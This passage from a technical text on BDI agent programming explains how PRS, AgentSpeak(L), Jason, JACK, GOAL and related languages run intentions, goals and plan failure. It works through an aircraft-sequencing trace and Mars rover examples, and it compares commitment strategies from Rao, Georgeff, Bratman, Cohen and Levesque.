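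Rao and Georgeff say that this loop captures the theory but is not a practical system. One reason is that it assumes the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions already include all their logical consequences. In step 7, for example, the program must determine whether its beliefs rule out a 19:00 landing, but the proof procedures it would need are not computable, so no algorithm is sure to finish with the right answer. The existing decision procedures for BDI logics cover propositional versions, which can express that something is always true but cannot express a general rule about individuals, such as one about every aircraft. The other reason is that Rao and Georgeff had not yet given any method for generating and comparing options in the time available.

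### What PRS and dMARS simplified

The practical version of the interpreter is a simplified form of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor, the distributed MultiAgent Reasoning System (dMARS). It keeps the main loop but simplifies what the loop works on.

Beliefs become a list of simple facts about the present. Each fact concerns particular things, as in "the wind at the next waypoint is 20 knots", and cannot contain an "or" or an "if". The program in the decision-tree example treated both a headwind and calm air as possible, but a PRS program could not record this directly. It would have to store one of the two, neither, or a fact the designer had invented for the purpose, such as "wind uncertain".

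The program stores ways of reaching goals as plan rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet, and a body that lists actions to perform and subgoals to achieve. The program looks up the rules that fit the event and its current beliefs, so it doesn't have to generate its options from scratch.

The program stores each intention as a stack of partly completed rules. When it reaches a subgoal in a rule's body, it finds a rule for the subgoal and places it on top. When the upper rule finishes, the lower one resumes. The program works out each sequence of actions only as needed, and it can have several stacks at once, some running and others waiting for a condition to come true. Rao and Georgeff also add a procedure at the end of each pass that determines which changes to the intentions to report as events. A designer can make the agent more or less committed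 to its intentions by choosing which changes the procedure reports.

Georgeff and Lansky's earlier paper, *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), shows why they wanted plans that were incomplete at the start. They used PRS to control a robot called Flakey in a space station scenario. An astronaut sends the robot for a wrench, and on the way it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets. It deals with the fault first and then fetches the wrench. Most planners of the time worked out the whole plan before moving. The PRS rule for reaching a room instead consists mainly of subgoals, such as planning a route, leaving the present room and following the route, and the robot decides how to achieve each subgoal only when it reaches that step.

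PRS also had *metalevel* rules, which are about the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. A metalevel rule might choose between two plan rules that both fit the situation, or estimate how much more time the agent can spend thinking. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989) give an example in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* from their work on faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. At one moment the program might have three intentions. One is suspended until the pressure in a fuel tank falls below a threshold, another has just posted the goal of connecting two subsystems, and the third is a metalevel rule for choosing how to connect them.

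The basic interpreter matches rules to events by unification alone. It fills in the variables in a rule until the rule's trigger and condition are the same as items on its lists, and it draws no further conclusions unless a metalevel rule calls for them. This puts a limit on the time each event takes to process, from which Georgeff and Ingrand derive a limit on how late the program can notice anything. Let *p* be the longest time that a basic action takes, *t* the longest time for matching rules to one event, and *n* the largest number of events per second. If a pass takes *R* seconds, at most *nR* events arrive during it, and matching them takes at most *nRt* seconds. With one action added, *R* = *p* + *nRt*, so

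*R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*)

If actions take up to 0.2 seconds, matching takes 0.05 seconds, and four events arrive each second, the program notices every event within 0.25 seconds. At twenty events a second, matching would take all the available time (*nt* = 1), and the program may fall behind for good. Lengthy deliberation does not weaken the guarantee on noticing events, because the interpreter can interrupt metalevel rules after each of their steps. The guarantee does not cover the time taken to decide on a response. Georgeff and Ingrand thought that suitable metalevel rules could limit that time too, but left the design of such rules to further research.

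### AgentSpeak(L)

Rao's AgentSpeak(L) reduces this design to a language small enough to define exactly. According to *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020), AgentSpeak(L) left out PRS's metalevel rules, graph-shaped plans and goals of keeping something true, and added inference over beliefs in the style of the logic programming language Prolog. At first it existed only on paper, and Michael Winikoff later implemented it.

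Every plan rule in AgentSpeak(L) has the form *trigger : context <- body*. The trigger is an event, marked + when a belief or goal is added and − when one is removed. The event +wind(strong) is a new belief that the wind is strong, and +!adjust is a new goal, with the exclamation mark indicating a goal to achieve. The context is what the agent must believe to use the rule. The body is a sequence of actions, goals to achieve, and tests of the agent's beliefs. Tests begin with a question mark. Words that start with a capital letter are variables.

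A rule is *relevant* to an event if its trigger unifies with the event, and *applicable* if its context condition also follows from the agent's current beliefs. On each pass the interpreter makes three choices, for which Rao defines three selection functions:

- S_E picks one event from those waiting.
- S_O picks one of the applicable plan rules for that event. If the event came from outside, the rule starts a new intention. If the event is a subgoal, the rule goes on top of the intention that posted it.
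- S_I picks one intention, and the interpreter executes the next step of the rule at the top of its stack.

If the step being executed is a goal to achieve, the interpreter posts a new event, and the intention waits until a rule for that goal is put on top of the intention's stack. Rao does not say how the three selection functions should choose, so the same program can behave differently under two interpreters that both follow the definition.

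### Five rules and a change of wind

The following program for QF001 is far simpler than anything in OASIS. "Wind" means headwind. In a light headwind the aircraft would arrive early, so it has to lose time, while in a strong one it must fly fast to arrive by 19:00.

```
R1   +slot(T)      : true          <- !adjust; confirm(T)
R2   +!adjust      : wind(light)   <- warn(follower); ask(slow)
R3   +!adjust      : wind(light)   <- ask(longer_path)
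R4   +!adjust      : wind(strong)  <- ask(fast)
R5   +wind(strong) : slot(T)       <- !adjust
```

Under R1, when the sequencing program assigns a landing time, the aircraft program adjusts the flight and then confirms the time. R2, R3 and R4 are ways to adjust the flight, and under R2 the aircraft program first warns the program for the aircraft behind. Under R5, the aircraft program adjusts the flight again if the wind becomes strong after the program has received a landing time.

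In the trace below, S_O takes the first applicable rule in the program and S_I takes the newest intention. The program starts with the belief wind(light). The landing time arrives on the first pass and the strong wind on the third. The table labels the two intentions A and B and lists each stack from the top rule down, with each rule's remaining steps in brackets. For brevity, finished rules leave the stack at once, and the table omits the removal of wind(light), an event that no rule matches.

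| Pass | Event and rule chosen | Step executed | Beliefs afterwards | Events waiting | Intentions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +slot(19:00), R1 | !adjust | wind(light), slot(19:00) | +!adjust for A | A: R1 [after adjust: confirm(19:00)] |
| 2 | +!adjust for A, R2 | warn(follower) | wind(light), slot(19:00) | none | A: R2 [ask(slow)], R1 [confirm(19:00)] |
| 3 | +wind(strong), R5 | !adjust | wind(strong), slot(19:00) | +!adjust for B | A: R2 [ask(slow)], R1 [confirm(19:00)]; B: R5 [waiting for adjust] |
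| 4 | +!adjust for B, R4 | ask(fast) | wind(strong), slot(19:00) | none | A: R2 [ask(slow)], R1 [confirm(19:00)] |
| 5 | none | ask(slow) | wind(strong), slot(19:00) | none | A: R1 [confirm(19:00)] |
| 6 | none | confirm(19:00) | wind(strong), slot(19:00) | none | none |

QF001 ends up flying slowly into a strong headwind, and the program confirms a landing time that the aircraft will miss. The program responded to the wind and requested the right speed on pass 4, but it then resumed the unfinished R2 and requested the wrong one. R2's context condition had been false since pass 3, but AgentSpeak(L) checks a rule's condition only when it selects the rule.

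PRS makes the same kind of commitment by default. Georgeff and Ingrand explain that if the system has decided to reach a goal through three subgoals, it will carry on with them even if a better way has since appeared, unless a metalevel rule overrides this. They defend this by arguing that a fast-changing world leaves no time for continual reassessment and that the reasons for choosing a plan usually turn out to be right, although in the trace they turned out wrong within one pass.

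If the wind had changed on pass 2 instead, R4 would have been the only applicable rule for intention A, and the program would have asked for a high speed twice, once for each intention, which is wasteful but harmless. Intention A would have responded to the change because R1 contains a subgoal, and the program chooses how to achieve a subgoal only when it reaches it. A programmer could fix R2 in the same way, by replacing ask(slow) with a subgoal whose rules check the wind again.

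Rao and Georgeff say that one of the main strengths of their approach is that programmers can add plan rules without modifying the existing ones. The example supports this only in a narrow sense. Suppose the programmer wrote R1 to R4 first and added R5 after noticing that the program ignored changes in the wind. None of the older rules would need editing, and R5 is sensible on its own. But the program would now issue two contradictory instructions, and the programmer would have to consider R2 and R5 together to foresee this.

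### Choosing which intention to run

The result also depends on S_I. Suppose the interpreter alternates between intentions and runs A on pass 3. The program then requests a low speed on that pass, posts B's subgoal on pass 4, confirms the landing time on pass 5 and requests a high speed on pass 6. QF001 ends at the right speed, but its crew first receives a pointless instruction to slow down.

Running the newest intention first is still a reasonable default, and the basic PRS interpreter also does this by putting new intentions ahead of existing ones. On the space shuttle, for example, a new intention often meant a new alarm. But older intentions may wait indefinitely. If the headwind repeatedly eased and strengthened, each increase would start another intention ahead of A, and the program might never confirm its landing time. PRS programmers could write metalevel rules that reorder the intentions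 by priority or by the time available.

Researchers have since built schedulers that look for such conflicts. The survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describes several:

- John Thangarajah and Lin Padgham compute in advance what each way of achieving a goal requires and changes. When the agent adopts a new goal, the scheduler checks whether it is sure to conflict with existing intentions, might conflict, or cannot. It defers a goal that the agent cannot achieve without conflict.
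- Waters and colleagues give priority to intentions for which the agent has rules in only a few situations, because a change in the environment is most likely to leave these without a usable rule.
- Yao and colleagues simulate many random orderings of the remaining steps and use the results to choose which intention to advance. Their method can also find helpful orderings, in which a step of one intention happens to make a blocked step of another possible.
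- AgentSpeak(XL) relies on the programmer to state which plans help or hinder one another.

All of these methods need information about what actions do, which the five rules above don't contain. With that information, the first method could defer B until A had finished, so QF001 would end up at the right speed. But a scheduler only decides the order of steps. The best response to the strong wind was to leave out ask(slow) entirely, and to do that the program needs a way to abandon part of an intention.

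### How later languages differ

JACK, Jason, Jadex, 2APL and GOAL all follow some version of this cycle. Jason extends AgentSpeak(L), and 2APL grew out of 3APL, another rule-based language of the 1990s. JACK and Jadex extend Java. JACK has had the most commercial use, according to Bordini and colleagues.

JACK and Jason normally execute one step of one intention per cycle, in order of arrival or in rotation. A Jason programmer can mark a plan rule as atomic, so that no other intention runs until the rule has finished. If R2 were atomic, the program would send ask(slow) on pass 3, and B would run and request a high speed only afterwards. This kind of fault is called a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Jason had atomic rules before anyone had defined them formally, and 2APL later provided a definition and its own implementation. JACK can also run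 several branches of one plan at the same time. The programmer decides whether the plan fails as soon as one branch fails or succeeds as soon as one branch succeeds, and whether the other branches may then finish.

De Silva and colleagues report that when several plan rules are usable, many languages pick one arbitrarily or take the first in the program. With the five rules above, taking the first usable one means that QF001 always tries to lose time by slowing down and considers the longer path only if that fails. JACK can make the choice between usable rules a goal, which a metalevel rule then handles. Such a rule could compare how often R2 and R3 have succeeded. In languages without this feature, developers have to rewrite part of the interpreter to change the default. Bordini and colleagues regard this as a general limitation of the languages, which provide mechanisms for selecting a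 ready-made plan and trying another when one fails, but leave developers to program most of the reasoning about which plan to select.

Tests inside a plan also differ between languages. An obvious repair for R2 is to insert the test ?wind(light) just before ask(slow). In 2APL, a plan that reaches a false test waits until the test becomes true. Intention A would stop there, and if the headwind eased at 18:55, the program would ask for a low speed then, fifteen minutes after deciding to. In Jason, a false test can instead trigger a rule for finding out the answer, perhaps by asking another program for its wind reading. If nothing makes the test true, the plan fails and the program can try another way of adjusting. In Jadex, rules can also match the unfinished steps of a failed plan and replace them.

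GOAL, which has beliefs and goals but no explicit intentions, departs furthest from the BDI design. On each cycle, a GOAL program applies a rule to select an action, which may combine several actions, and performs it completely. If warning the follower and requesting a low speed were separate actions, the program would select again after the warning, detect the strong wind and request a high speed. If they were one combined action, it would complete both before checking the wind again. In either case, the program could not later resume a half-finished plan. GOAL's designers left out intentions mainly to simplify the cycle, although Koen Hindriks has argued that GOAL's modules can act as a form of intention. Because a GOAL program doesn't store its progress through a plan, the programmer has to write rules that select the right next action from beliefs and goals alone.

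### How much of the logic survives

Rao observed in 1996 that implementers had treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, whereas the logic treats them as modal operators. In the logic, the axioms for belief follow from how the possible worlds are linked. A program stores beliefs as entries in a list, so the axioms hold only if the interpreter, or the way the programmer uses it, makes them hold.

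| Property in the logic | In a program like the one traced above |
|---|---|
| Beliefs do not contradict one another | Survives if the list contains only positive facts, although "light" and "strong" can both be on it unless an update removes one |
| The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs | Lost, apart from the inferences that matching and stored rules provide |
| If the agent lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it | Survives in effect, because the program can check the list |
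| If the agent intends something, it believes that it does | Survives in PRS, whose rules can refer to current goals and intentions, but not in AgentSpeak(L), which has no metalevel |
| Intentions are consistent | Lost |
| The agent believes that its goals are achievable | Lost, because a program can post a goal for which it has no usable rule |
| If the agent intends one basic action now, it does it | Survives only for the intention that S_I picks |
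| The agent need not intend the side effects of what it intends | Survives, because the stacks contain only what the rules put there |

The most serious loss is the consistency of intentions. After pass 3 of the trace, the program has one stack that will request a low speed and another that will lead it to request a high one. Intentions can filter out new options, as Bratman wanted, only if they are consistent. In Rao and Georgeff's abstract loop, every update to the intentions has to pass a compatibility check. AgentSpeak(L) has no such check, so it adds a new intention regardless of what the others contain. The schedulers described above restore part of this check for programs that specify what their actions do.

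Losing logical closure matters less, since no working program could derive every consequence of its beliefs, but the designer has to write rules for the inferences the program needs. A program that believes wind(strong) and ask(slow) does not conclude that it will be late unless someone has written a rule for that inference.

The program represents intention better than the logic does in one respect, because it distinguishes a necessary means from a side effect. While R2 is running, the stack records the request for a low speed as a means of achieving the adjustment, and the adjustment as part of dealing with the 19:00 slot. It does not include the extra minutes that passengers spend in the air, which are a side effect.

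Rao responded by starting with a simple language rather than with a logic that a program would then have to obey. He defined exactly how each pass changes the agent's state, then described parts of that state, from the outside, as beliefs, desires and intentions. This makes it possible to prove things about the program itself. For the aircraft program, one could prove that if S_I never passes over an intention forever and no action fails, choosing R2 always leads to ask(slow). This holds however the wind changes in between, which is the program's fault.

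Such proofs apply only to languages, or parts of languages, that have a formal definition. PRS had none until 2018, when de Silva and colleagues formally defined a significant part of it. Bordini and colleagues note that several extensions of Jason that programmers have found useful, including its modules and its operators for running steps concurrently, still had no formal definition in 2020.

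## How goals are stored, pursued and dropped

The aircraft program traced above finished both of its goals to adjust the flight, yet QF001 was left flying slowly into a strong headwind. The program treated each goal as finished because it had completed every step of the rule it chose. None of the five rules specifies what result the adjustment should achieve.

### A procedure to carry out or a condition to make true

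A *procedural* goal is to carry out a course of action, and it ends when the action ends. A *declarative* goal is to make a condition true, and it ends when the agent believes the condition is true. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (2001), Hindriks, de Boer and colleagues pointed out that logics of agency treated goals as conditions, while the programming languages of the time treated them as sequences of actions. They designed the programming language GOAL to close this gap.

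One task written both ways shows the difference. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, use a scenario based on a real incident with Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997. Its commands for one Martian day were to back up to a rock named Soufflé, place the spectrometer arm on it, take extensive measurements, and drive a long way to another rock. The rover positioned itself wrongly, so the spectrometer collected no useful data, and it could not visit the rock again. As a declarative goal, the task becomes:

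achieve(dawn, explored(Soufflé), dusk ∧ ¬explored(Soufflé))

The first part is the condition for adopting the goal, the second is success and the third is failure.

| | Four commands | Declarative goal |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can learn | What the rover will do next, but not why | What the rover is meant to bring about, but not how |
| When it ends | After the fourth command | When the rover believes it has explored Soufflé, or at dusk |
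| If the measurements are useless | The rover drives on | The rover looks for another plan |
| If the rover already has the data | It measures again | It drops the goal |

The last row matters because goals are sometimes met by accident. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how agents revise their intentions, describes a rover backing up to a collection bin to deposit its rocks. Its wheels slip and one rock falls into the bin. The rover's plan has gone wrong, but the goal for that rock is met, so the rover should not take the rock out and deposit it again. A program can detect this only if it stores the goal's condition and can compare it with its beliefs.

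The comparison is reliable only if the beliefs are accurate. If Sojourner had recorded explored(Soufflé) as soon as the measurements finished, the declarative goal would have ended just as wrongly as the command sequence. This could happen under the semantics of Harland and colleagues, who assume that an action succeeds whenever its precondition is true. They describe this assumption as a design decision and leave actions that check their own results to other work.

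De Silva and colleagues class PRS, JACK, Jason and Jadex as procedural, and GOAL, 2APL and the later versions of 3APL as declarative. The line is not sharp. Bordini and colleagues credit Jadex with an early implementation of several goal types, including goals to achieve a condition, and Jason programmers can imitate declarative goals with patterns of rules. For example:

```
D1   +!on_time : on_time      <- true
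D2   +!on_time : not on_time  <- !adjust; !on_time
```

D1 ends the goal if the aircraft is already on time. D2 adjusts the flight and then posts the goal again, so the program would have detected that its speed was too low, provided it had a rule for working out on_time from the speed and the wind. Without a pattern like D1 and D2, the name of a procedural goal can mislead a reader. "Adjust" sounds like an outcome, but the interpreter uses the word only to look up rules, and it would behave the same way if the programmer had called the goal "g17".

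### Testing, maintaining and ordering conditions over time

A belief test such as ?wind(light) is also a goal, called a *test goal*, although most languages allow it only as a step inside a plan.

A maintenance goal keeps a condition true. An ordinary achievement goal would not do this: if a rover with a full battery adopted the goal of having at least 10% charge, it would drop the goal immediately. Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal as

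maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F)

where κ is again the condition for adopting it, C the condition to maintain, and S and F success and failure. R is a goal that the agent adopts if C becomes false, and P is one that it adopts if it predicts that C will become false. In their battery example, C is a charge of at least 10%, R is to recharge to 30% and P is to recharge to 60%. S is simply "false", so the goal never succeeds and lasts as long as the rover does.

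Both types are special cases of temporally extended goals, which are formulas about a whole course of events. The symbols come from the temporal logic described earlier.

| Goal | Formula | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | ◇φ | Eventually explore Soufflé | Declarative languages, or others through patterns |
| Maintain | □φ | Always have at least 10% charge | PRS and Jadex, among others |
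| Preserve until | ψ U φ | Stay in radio range until the data are sent | PRS has a close relative, in which φ is a procedure |
| Achieve, then maintain | ◇(φ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | Reach 6,000 feet and hold it until cleared to land | Research proposals |

According to de Silva and colleagues, most agent languages support only special cases of temporal goals, such as achievement and maintenance goals. Researchers have sketched how to translate richer temporal formulas into combinations of these.

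### One goal's day on Mars

Harland and colleagues give every goal one of five states. A *pending* goal is waiting for the agent to act on it, and an *active* goal has a plan or needs one. A *monitoring* goal is a maintenance goal whose condition currently holds. A *suspended* goal is on hold, and an *aborting* goal is one for which the agent is running the final clean-up. Each goal has a list of rules that pair a condition with an operation. For example, a rule might suspend the goal if the battery goal is active.

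They trace a simplified version of the rover Curiosity through one day. Its goals are to run experiments, maintain its charge, investigate promising rocks and return to base before dusk. The table follows the experiment goal.

| Event | State of the experiment goal | Steps left in its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | Pending | No plan yet |
| The rover activates the goal and finds a plan | Active | Four |
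| It predicts a low battery during the third step | Suspended | Two |
| The battery is full | Active | Two |
| It sees a promising rock during the fourth step | Suspended | One |
| It has analysed the rock, and dusk is near | Aborting | Save the partial results |
| The results are safe | Removed | None |

The experiment goal never succeeds. The success condition would have removed it if the rover had finished in time, as happened to the rock goal, and the failure condition would have removed it if dusk had come first. *Dropping* a goal immediately deletes it and its plans, whereas *aborting* it first runs a clean-up procedure, which here saves the results. The semantics assumes that clean-up never fails.

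Success and failure both lead to the same drop operation, so a goal's absence doesn't show whether the agent achieved it. A plan that depends on a subgoal therefore waits for the subgoal to end, whatever the outcome, and then tests whether the agent believes the subgoal's success condition.

When a suspended achievement goal becomes active again, the agent discards the old plan and looks for a plan again, because the world may have changed. This rule would have helped QF001. If the aircraft program had suspended its first adjustment while it handled the strong wind, it would have chosen again on resuming and requested a high speed. The 2014 semantics leaves out the special procedures that a designer might attach to suspending and resuming. Harland, Morley and colleagues later gave a combined semantics for these operations on both goals and plans in *Aborting, Suspending, and Resuming Goals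 and Plans in BDI Agents*.

A second version of the Mars example shows how easily the conditions can conflict. Here the rover secures itself at dusk, suspends its experiments overnight and resumes them at dawn. But the experiment goal, as first written, fails at dusk if the work is unfinished, and this failure condition also applies to suspended goals. Unless the designer changes that condition too, the rules will delete the goal during the night.

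### When a plan fails

A goal may still be achievable after a plan for it fails, so most languages give the agent a way to recover. The simplest is for the programmer to write clean-up code. In JAM, a Java-based relative of PRS, each plan can have a failure procedure for this, which runs without interruption and cannot post subgoals. In Jason, recovery works more like pursuing an ordinary goal. If the plan for !adjust fails, the interpreter suspends the intention and posts the event −!adjust. A rule for that event might then cancel a pending speed request and post !adjust again.

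When a plan fails, some BDI languages, including JACK and CAN (the abstract language that Harland and colleagues use), automatically try another plan rule for the same goal. JACK can check the rules' context conditions when the goal first arises and store the usable rules for later. This saves time, but the agent may later use a rule whose condition no longer holds. CAN checks the conditions again after a failure. It does not normally retry a rule that has failed, even if the cause of the failure has since gone away.

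If no rule for the goal is left, the agent backtracks to the parent goal, whose plan posted the failed one, and tries another way of achieving that. It can continue in this way up to the top-level goal. Suppose QF001 is going to arrive three minutes before its slot, and its program has these rules:

```
L1   +!get_slot  : true       <- !lose_time; confirm
L2   +!get_slot  : ahead(B)   <- swap(B); confirm
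L3   +!lose_time : true       <- ask(slow)
L4   +!lose_time : path_free  <- ask(longer_path)
```

The program tries L1 and then L3, but the crew refuses to slow down. It can't use L4 because other traffic is in the way. No rule is left for !lose_time, so L1 also fails, and the program backtracks to !get_slot and selects L2. It then trades slots with the flight ahead. QF001 lands early, which makes flight B late even though flight B had no problem.

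A controller who had spent months watching this program slow aircraft down would probably not expect it to delay someone else's flight. Yet its goal has not changed, and anyone could have read L2 in the plan library. It is harder to foresee which failures will lead the program to use L2. The semantics of Harland and colleagues also permits an agent to generate plans while it runs, and such an agent could use a plan that nobody had written.

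Bordini and colleagues count backtracking among the main strengths of BDI languages because it keeps an agent working when conditions change, but it also causes the surprise. A declarative goal makes the agent even more persistent, since the agent looks for another plan if the first one finishes without making the condition true. Designers can limit the search with a failure condition or with what Leask, reporting work by Duff and colleagues, calls a passive maintenance goal, which triggers no action and only restricts what the agent may do. "Never delay another flight" would rule out L2, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

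Persistence can also be wasteful. CANPlan2, an extension of CAN that Bordini and colleagues describe, drops goals as soon as they become impossible and gives up on a blocked subgoal if the parent goal has another plan. Harland and colleagues go further by having the agent drop an achievement goal whenever it finds no plan for it. They considered suspending the goal instead, but thought that suspended goals might accumulate. As a result, if a passing storm blocks a goal for five minutes, the agent no longer has that goal when the storm clears.

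### How an agent detects conflicts between intentions

The schedulers described earlier detect interference between intentions in two main ways. Both start from a *goal-plan tree*, which has a goal at the root, the alternative plans for achieving it on the next level, and each plan's steps and subgoals below that. The agent needs to complete only one of the plans to achieve the goal, including every step and subgoal in that plan.

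Thangarajah and Padgham's method condenses the tree into *summary information*, which records what the goal will certainly need or change and what it might. Suppose a rover has two plans for running its experiments, which use 30 and 50 units of energy, and two for analysing a rock, which use 40 and 60. Together the goals need at least 70 units and at most 110. With 120 units in the battery, the rover can safely pursue both, and with 60 the goals certainly conflict. With 90 they might conflict, but only if the rover uses the higher-energy plan for both goals.

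Energy is an easy case because the order of the steps makes no difference. More often, one step undoes a condition that another step needs, so the order matters. Suppose a rover has one intention to drive to rock A and measure it, and another to drive to rock B and photograph it. If each intention keeps its own steps in order, there are six ways to interleave the four steps. Only the two in which the rover finishes with one rock before driving to the other work. In the other four, it tries to measure or photograph a rock it has already left.

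Simulation finds these failures by running through the orderings and checking whether each step's preconditions still hold, but the number of orderings grows quickly with the length of the plans. Two plans of four steps each can be interleaved in 70 ways, and two plans of ten steps each in 184,756, before the agent considers any alternative plans. Yao and colleagues' scheduler therefore simulates a random sample of orderings, which may miss the only one that works. An agent that instead applies summary information to whole plans may delay a goal that it could have fitted in by ordering the steps carefully.

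In the Curiosity example, the designer resolves conflicts by hand, with rules that suspend or abort the experiments whenever a more important goal is active. De Silva and colleagues object that this requires the developer to anticipate how goals will interact, which they think is probably infeasible for agents that run for a long time. The number of pairs to consider rises from six with four goals to 780 with forty.

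### Whether to adopt a goal at all

De Silva and colleagues also noted in 2020 that most BDI languages do not support deliberation about whether to adopt a goal. The agent treats a goal it receives as one to pursue, and deliberates only about how and when. An agent could decide whether to adopt a goal while it is pending, but Harland and colleagues do not model how. In their semantics, a decision to activate, suspend or drop a goal appears among the agent's beliefs, and the rules then determine its effects.

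In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan present GROVE, a model of how an agent decides which goals to pursue. On each cycle the agent updates its beliefs, removes any goals that have come true, and adds or removes goals at the request of users or other agents. It then compares the possible ways of interleaving its plans, including those that achieve only some of the goals, and rules out any if it prefers another. It executes the next action from one of those that remain. The comparison takes account of what the agent has already done, and when the agent changes course it discards as little of this work as possible.

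Suppose a rover has room for two rocks and is on its way to collect A and B when it receives a request for C. If it prefers the pair A and C to the other pairs, its next actions will lead to A and C. The rover becomes committed to particular goals as it acts, because each action leaves fewer of the original possibilities open, so it doesn't adopt C and drop B in a separate step. Leask and colleagues show that every course of action GROVE allows is also possible under the life cycle of Harland and colleagues, which also allows others.

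GROVE is an idealised model, and comparing every interleaving is impractical for the reason given above, so Leask adds a bounded version that examines only a sample. Both versions also need a preference ordering. Leask and colleagues expect a developer to provide it, so the developer takes on much of the difficulty of choosing goals. The agent also does not invent goals. For that, de Silva and colleagues point to research on *goal reasoning*, which studies how agents can generate and manage their own.

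A reader also learns less from a GROVE agent's list of goals than from the aircraft program's. The agent can keep a goal on the list indefinitely while preferring courses of action that leave it out, which in practice amounts to declining the request. To predict what the agent will do, the reader also needs its preference ordering.

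## When an agent should reconsider its intentions

The aircraft program traced earlier requested a low speed after the wind had strengthened, because none of its rules reopened a choice it had already made. Reopening the choice at every report would also have been a mistake, since an agent forms intentions to avoid constantly deliberating again. Bratman and colleagues designed their 1988 agent, later called the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA), around this problem.

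### A filter with an override

In IRMA, a means-end reasoner proposes options for filling in the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes the agent has noticed. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the plans. The agent deliberates about options that fit, and the filter normally discards any that conflict with something the agent already intends.

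The filter override works alongside the filter and contains conditions, written by the designer, under which the agent should still consider an option that is incompatible with an existing intention. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting intention and weighs it against the option. It may still keep the intention.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter could look only for overlaps in time and place, which fast algorithms can find, so that filtering takes less computation than deliberation. They accept that such a filter will make mistakes, letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and blocking some that don't.

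Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty display, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. The table shows six things that could happen next.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube, so reconsidering pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but working this out cost more than it gained |
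| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, so the deliberation was wasted |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the new one | No | Rosie saves the effort of comparing them |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and easy to compare | No | Rosie loses a better option |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but slow to compare | No | Rosie installs the worse tube and is right to, because comparing them would have displaced important work |

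Bratman and colleagues call Rosie *cautious* in the first three cases and *bold* in the others. The last two cases end with the same tube in the display and differ only in how much effort deliberation would have taken. An observer who checked only whether Rosie chose the best tube would therefore wrongly count both as failures.

No override could get all six cases right, because if it reopened a question only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and take the new option. The designer therefore has to choose which mistake to risk, since reducing wasted deliberation increases missed opportunities, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, even though this will waste time when the tube is old. If new tubes are much alike, Rosie should ignore spares and occasionally miss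 a better one. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier to trigger after too many missed opportunities.

### Three ways to be committed

The override deals with better options. An agent also needs to know what to do when an intention has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, answered this with the idea of a *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is false now, has the goal that p will be true later, and keeps this goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. In the notation used earlier, this is roughly

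BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ [GOAL(◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p))]

An intention, on their account, is a special kind of persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff call this form of commitment fanatical, to distinguish it from a weaker, *relativised* form in which the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that some further condition q is false. This condition is usually the agent's reason for having the goal. For the aircraft program, q might be that the sequencing program still requires QF001 at 19:00.

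Rao and Georgeff defined three commitment strategies in their branching-time logic:

- Blind: INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) U BEL(φ))
- Single-minded: INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional(◇φ))))
- Open-minded: INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(◇φ))))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up once it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent may do so once success is no longer its goal. Despite its name, Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent is close to the single-minded one, because it can give up a goal it believes is impossible.

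Suppose φ is "QF001 lands at 19:00". In one case, a headwind makes it impossible for the aircraft to land at 19:00. In the other, the aircraft could still land at 19:00, but the sequencing program cancels the slot.

| Commitment | 19:00 becomes unreachable | The slot is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying for 19:00 | Keeps trying for 19:00 |
| Single-minded | Gives up | Keeps trying for 19:00 |
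| Open-minded | Gives up, if it must believe its goals possible | Gives up |
| Persistent goal | Gives up | Keeps trying for 19:00 |
| Persistent goal, relative to the slot | Gives up | Gives up |

The first entry for the open-minded program depends on which version of realism the designer chose. The open-minded formula mentions only goals, so the headwind can affect the intention only through an axiom that links goals to beliefs. Under strong realism, a program that stops believing it can land at 19:00 must also drop that goal, and it can then drop the intention.

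Strong realism also requires an agent to believe that what it intends is possible. The blind program must keep its intention to land at 19:00, so it cannot come to believe that landing then is impossible and has to ignore the wind report. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff described blind commitment as refusing any change in beliefs or desires that conflicts with the agent's commitments.

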